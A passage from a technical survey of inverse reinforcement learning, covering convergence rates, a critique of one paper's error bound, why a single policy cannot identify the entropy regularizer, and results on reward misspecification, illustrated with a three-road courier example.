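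GenPQR, the two-step method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, has a similar guarantee. If the model classes are simple and fit well, its average squared error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of observed transitions. The bound grows with 1/(1−γ)² and with any mismatch between the expert's data and the actions whose reward the observer assumes is known.

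GenPQR's bound on the squared error also contains the factor 2/p, where p is the smallest action probability. This factor comes from converting KL divergence to squared error in ln π. For the same step, Belomestny and colleagues obtain a constant times ln(1/p) + 2. At p = 0.01, 2/p is 200 and ln(1/p) + 2 is about 6.6, so GenPQR's bound is probably looser than it needs to be.

The experiments with GenPQR used a simulated environment and 100 random seeds. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, the reference action became rarer and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

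Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks of fixed length and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls like 1/n for n independent demonstrations, provided that changing the weights in any direction affects behaviour. They measure the error by its effect on behaviour, so a mistake in a direction that barely changes the policy adds little to it. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, beyond the minimum that the features allow, falls at the same rate. Doubling the data therefore halves this excess, whereas earlier bounds required four times as much data to halve it. Their result doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

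They also compare fitting the reward by maximum likelihood with fitting it by the max-min objective used in IRL. The two methods agree when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the max-min problem stays convex but may be less data-efficient, while maximum likelihood can become non-convex and hard to solve. They leave open whether any method is both data-efficient and easy to compute in that case. This work is also purely theoretical.

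Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, look for a reward in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to predict the tokens of example responses. They add a penalty ψ on the reward to the max-min objective. If ψ is strongly convex with constant μ, they state that

‖r̂ − r\*‖ ≤ ‖d_π − d_E‖/μ

where r̂ is the best reward against the learner's policy π, r\* is the reward at the solution, and d_π and d_E count visits. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution. But the gradient of ψ at r\* would then be zero, so r\* would be the reward with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert did. If ψ is a sum of squares, that reward is zero everywhere, and the agent just maximizes entropy. The bound does hold if one replaces the expert's visits with those of the solution's own policy, which generally differs from the expert's.

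Even the corrected bound doesn't cover fine-tuning, because the proof that fine-tuning is a form of IRL uses a linear penalty, for which μ is zero. The reward in that proof is log π, which is sensitive to rare tokens.

The experiments test whether the reward is useful, not how accurate it is. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 100,000 examples. They then trained each one further, using as the reward the difference between its log-probabilities and those of a half-trained copy. An AI judge preferred the result to the fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When the copy's log-probabilities were not subtracted, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them alone as the reward favours short responses.

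All four works cover only Shannon entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 framework allows other convex penalties, but its rate is the slower 1/√n. They list faster rates for other regularizers as future work.

### One policy cannot reveal the regularizer

A policy that gives every action positive probability has a gradient reward for every differentiable, strongly convex Ω. Even knowing the policy exactly therefore gives no information about the agent's regularizer or temperature.

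Estimating the regularizer and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem, even if the learner prefers the simplest combination of a reward and a model of behaviour. Some degenerate combinations always fit the data and are about as simple as the intended one, according to a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

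An action with zero probability would rule out steep regularizers, but a finite record can't distinguish an action the agent never takes from one it takes very rarely.

An observer learns more by watching how behaviour changes when the reward changes. If the observer pays the courier 0.5 extra on road A and she has a Shannon penalty with λ = 1, her policy moves from (0.449, 0.368, 0.183) to (0.574, 0.285, 0.141). The ratio of the probabilities of roads B and C stays at 2.01. An agent with a quadratic Tsallis penalty and the same starting policy would move to (0.783, 0.201, 0.016), which preserves the difference between those two probabilities rather than their ratio.

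The test is weaker if the temperature is also unknown. After the payment, a Tsallis agent with λ = 2.68 would take road A as often as the Shannon agent, but road C on 12.1% of trips instead of 14.1%. Telling the two agents apart takes on the order of a thousand trips.

### Reading a Shannon agent as a Tsallis agent

Suppose the courier has a Shannon penalty with λ = 1, but an observer assumes quadratic Tsallis entropy with the same λ. The true gaps in value between road A and the other two are 0.20 and 0.90. The observer estimates these gaps as 0.08 and 0.27 by taking differences between probabilities instead of between their logarithms.

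The recovered rewards still put the roads in the same order with the wrong regularizer. When a regularizer applies the same function to each action's probability and sums the results, its gradient rises with the probability, so the more frequent action always gets the higher reward. But the ratio between the reward gaps changes from 4.5 to 3.3.

This error matters when a decision adds up gaps or compares them. Suppose roadworks force the courier either to take road B on four trips or to take road C on one trip and road A on the other three. By her true values, she loses 0.80 with the first option and 0.90 with the second, so she prefers the first. By the observer's values, the losses are 0.33 and 0.27, so the observer picks the second.

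Errors can be larger when comparing states with different numbers of actions. An expert might take one action 2% of the time and another 1% in a state with a hundred actions, but split 60% to 40% in a state with only two. Under Shannon entropy at λ = 1, the gap between the two actions is 0.69 in the first state and 0.41 in the second. Under quadratic Tsallis entropy, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.20. The two regularizers therefore give opposite answers about which state makes a mistake worse for the expert.

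A wrong temperature is less harmful because it multiplies every gap by the same factor, so both comparisons would still be correct. It causes problems only when someone weighs the recovered reward against something with a known scale, such as a cost in money. Villin and colleagues bound how suboptimal an expert looks to a learner who assumes the wrong temperature. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch quadruples it.

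### How much misspecification the inverse problem tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For the Shannon-regularized model, they prove that assuming the wrong temperature does not change the ranking, but any other error can. In the roadworks example, the ranking changes when the observer assumes the wrong regularizer.

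A less demanding goal is to recover a reward with the right optimal policies in the original, unpenalized problem. The Boltzmann-rational model, which applies a softmax to the ordinary action values, can meet this goal even when it describes the agent incorrectly, as long as the agent gives every action positive probability and takes the best actions most often. But an agent with an entropy bonus may not take the best actions most often. If the courier's second stop offered two equally good choices, the bonus would raise road B's regularized value from 0.80 to 1.42. She would take B most often, although A still has the highest return.

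Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors can be. They remove shaping and scale from two rewards and then compute the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if the rankings are opposite. They prove that, for any model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

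The reason is that some agents are almost indifferent between their options. Suppose one courier gets a reward of 0.001 on road A, another gets −0.001 there, and both get 0 on the other roads. At λ = 1, their probabilities of taking road A differ by only 0.0004, yet their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The theorem concerns a guarantee that must cover such agents too. The original courier has clear preferences, so mistaking road C's probability of 0.183 for 0.193 changes the reward recovered for that road by only 0.05.

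A second theorem rules out any error bound below 0.5 when the observer assumes a wrong discount factor, however close it is to the true one, if actions affect the next state. Suppose the true factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer then regards adding 91 to the reward of road B and subtracting 100 at the second stop as harmless shaping. At the true discount factor, the change adds 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1 to the value of road B, which makes road B look best. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong transition probabilities.

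Skalse and Abate analyse Shannon entropy and leave other regularizers to future work, but their 2024 theorems apply to any regularized MDP with a strongly convex Ω. The proofs require only that the policy changes continuously with the reward and is unaffected by shaping or by any change that leaves each action's expected reward the same. Choosing a different strongly convex regularizer therefore doesn't avoid these problems.

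### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The discount example needs a shaping term of 100 in a problem whose rewards are at most 1. An observer who knows a limit on the size of rewards can exclude such a large term. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards in this way, or using a weaker measure of distance, but they warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward.

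Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also have a negative result. With continuous actions, they can construct an expert who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. They consider such an expert unlikely in practice, because the construction alters the expert's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

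Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, with constant c > 0. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence of the assumed model from the expert's behaviour under the true reward. A better model of the expert therefore guarantees a smaller worst-case error. The bound leaves out sampling error, because it compares the estimate with the one the correct model would give from the same data.

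The bound is loose when the constant c is small. For a Shannon agent with two actions and λ = 1, c is the smallest value of π(1−π) that the parameters allow. If the rarer action's probability can fall to 0.01, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by 202. The divergence can also be infinite, and then the bound places no limit on the error. For example, given the courier's true values, the quadratic Tsallis model at λ = 1 gives road C zero probability, but she takes it on 18% of trips.

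Skalse and Abate object that the theorem requires the data to determine a unique reward, which they rarely do, and that nobody has established how often the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simple navigation problem violates it. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, some of which used demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

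Larger errors in the model did matter in simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021). Wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational impaired reward inference far more than the person's irrationality did when the observer knew its type. In one case, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a distant one, and the observer concluded that the distant reward was not much larger.

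Another option is to aim only for good imitation of the expert. The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 holds even if no reward in the assumed class explains the expert's behaviour. The estimate then converges to the reward whose Shannon-optimal policy comes closest to that behaviour. This guarantees good imitation within the limits of the features, but the reward may still be wrong.
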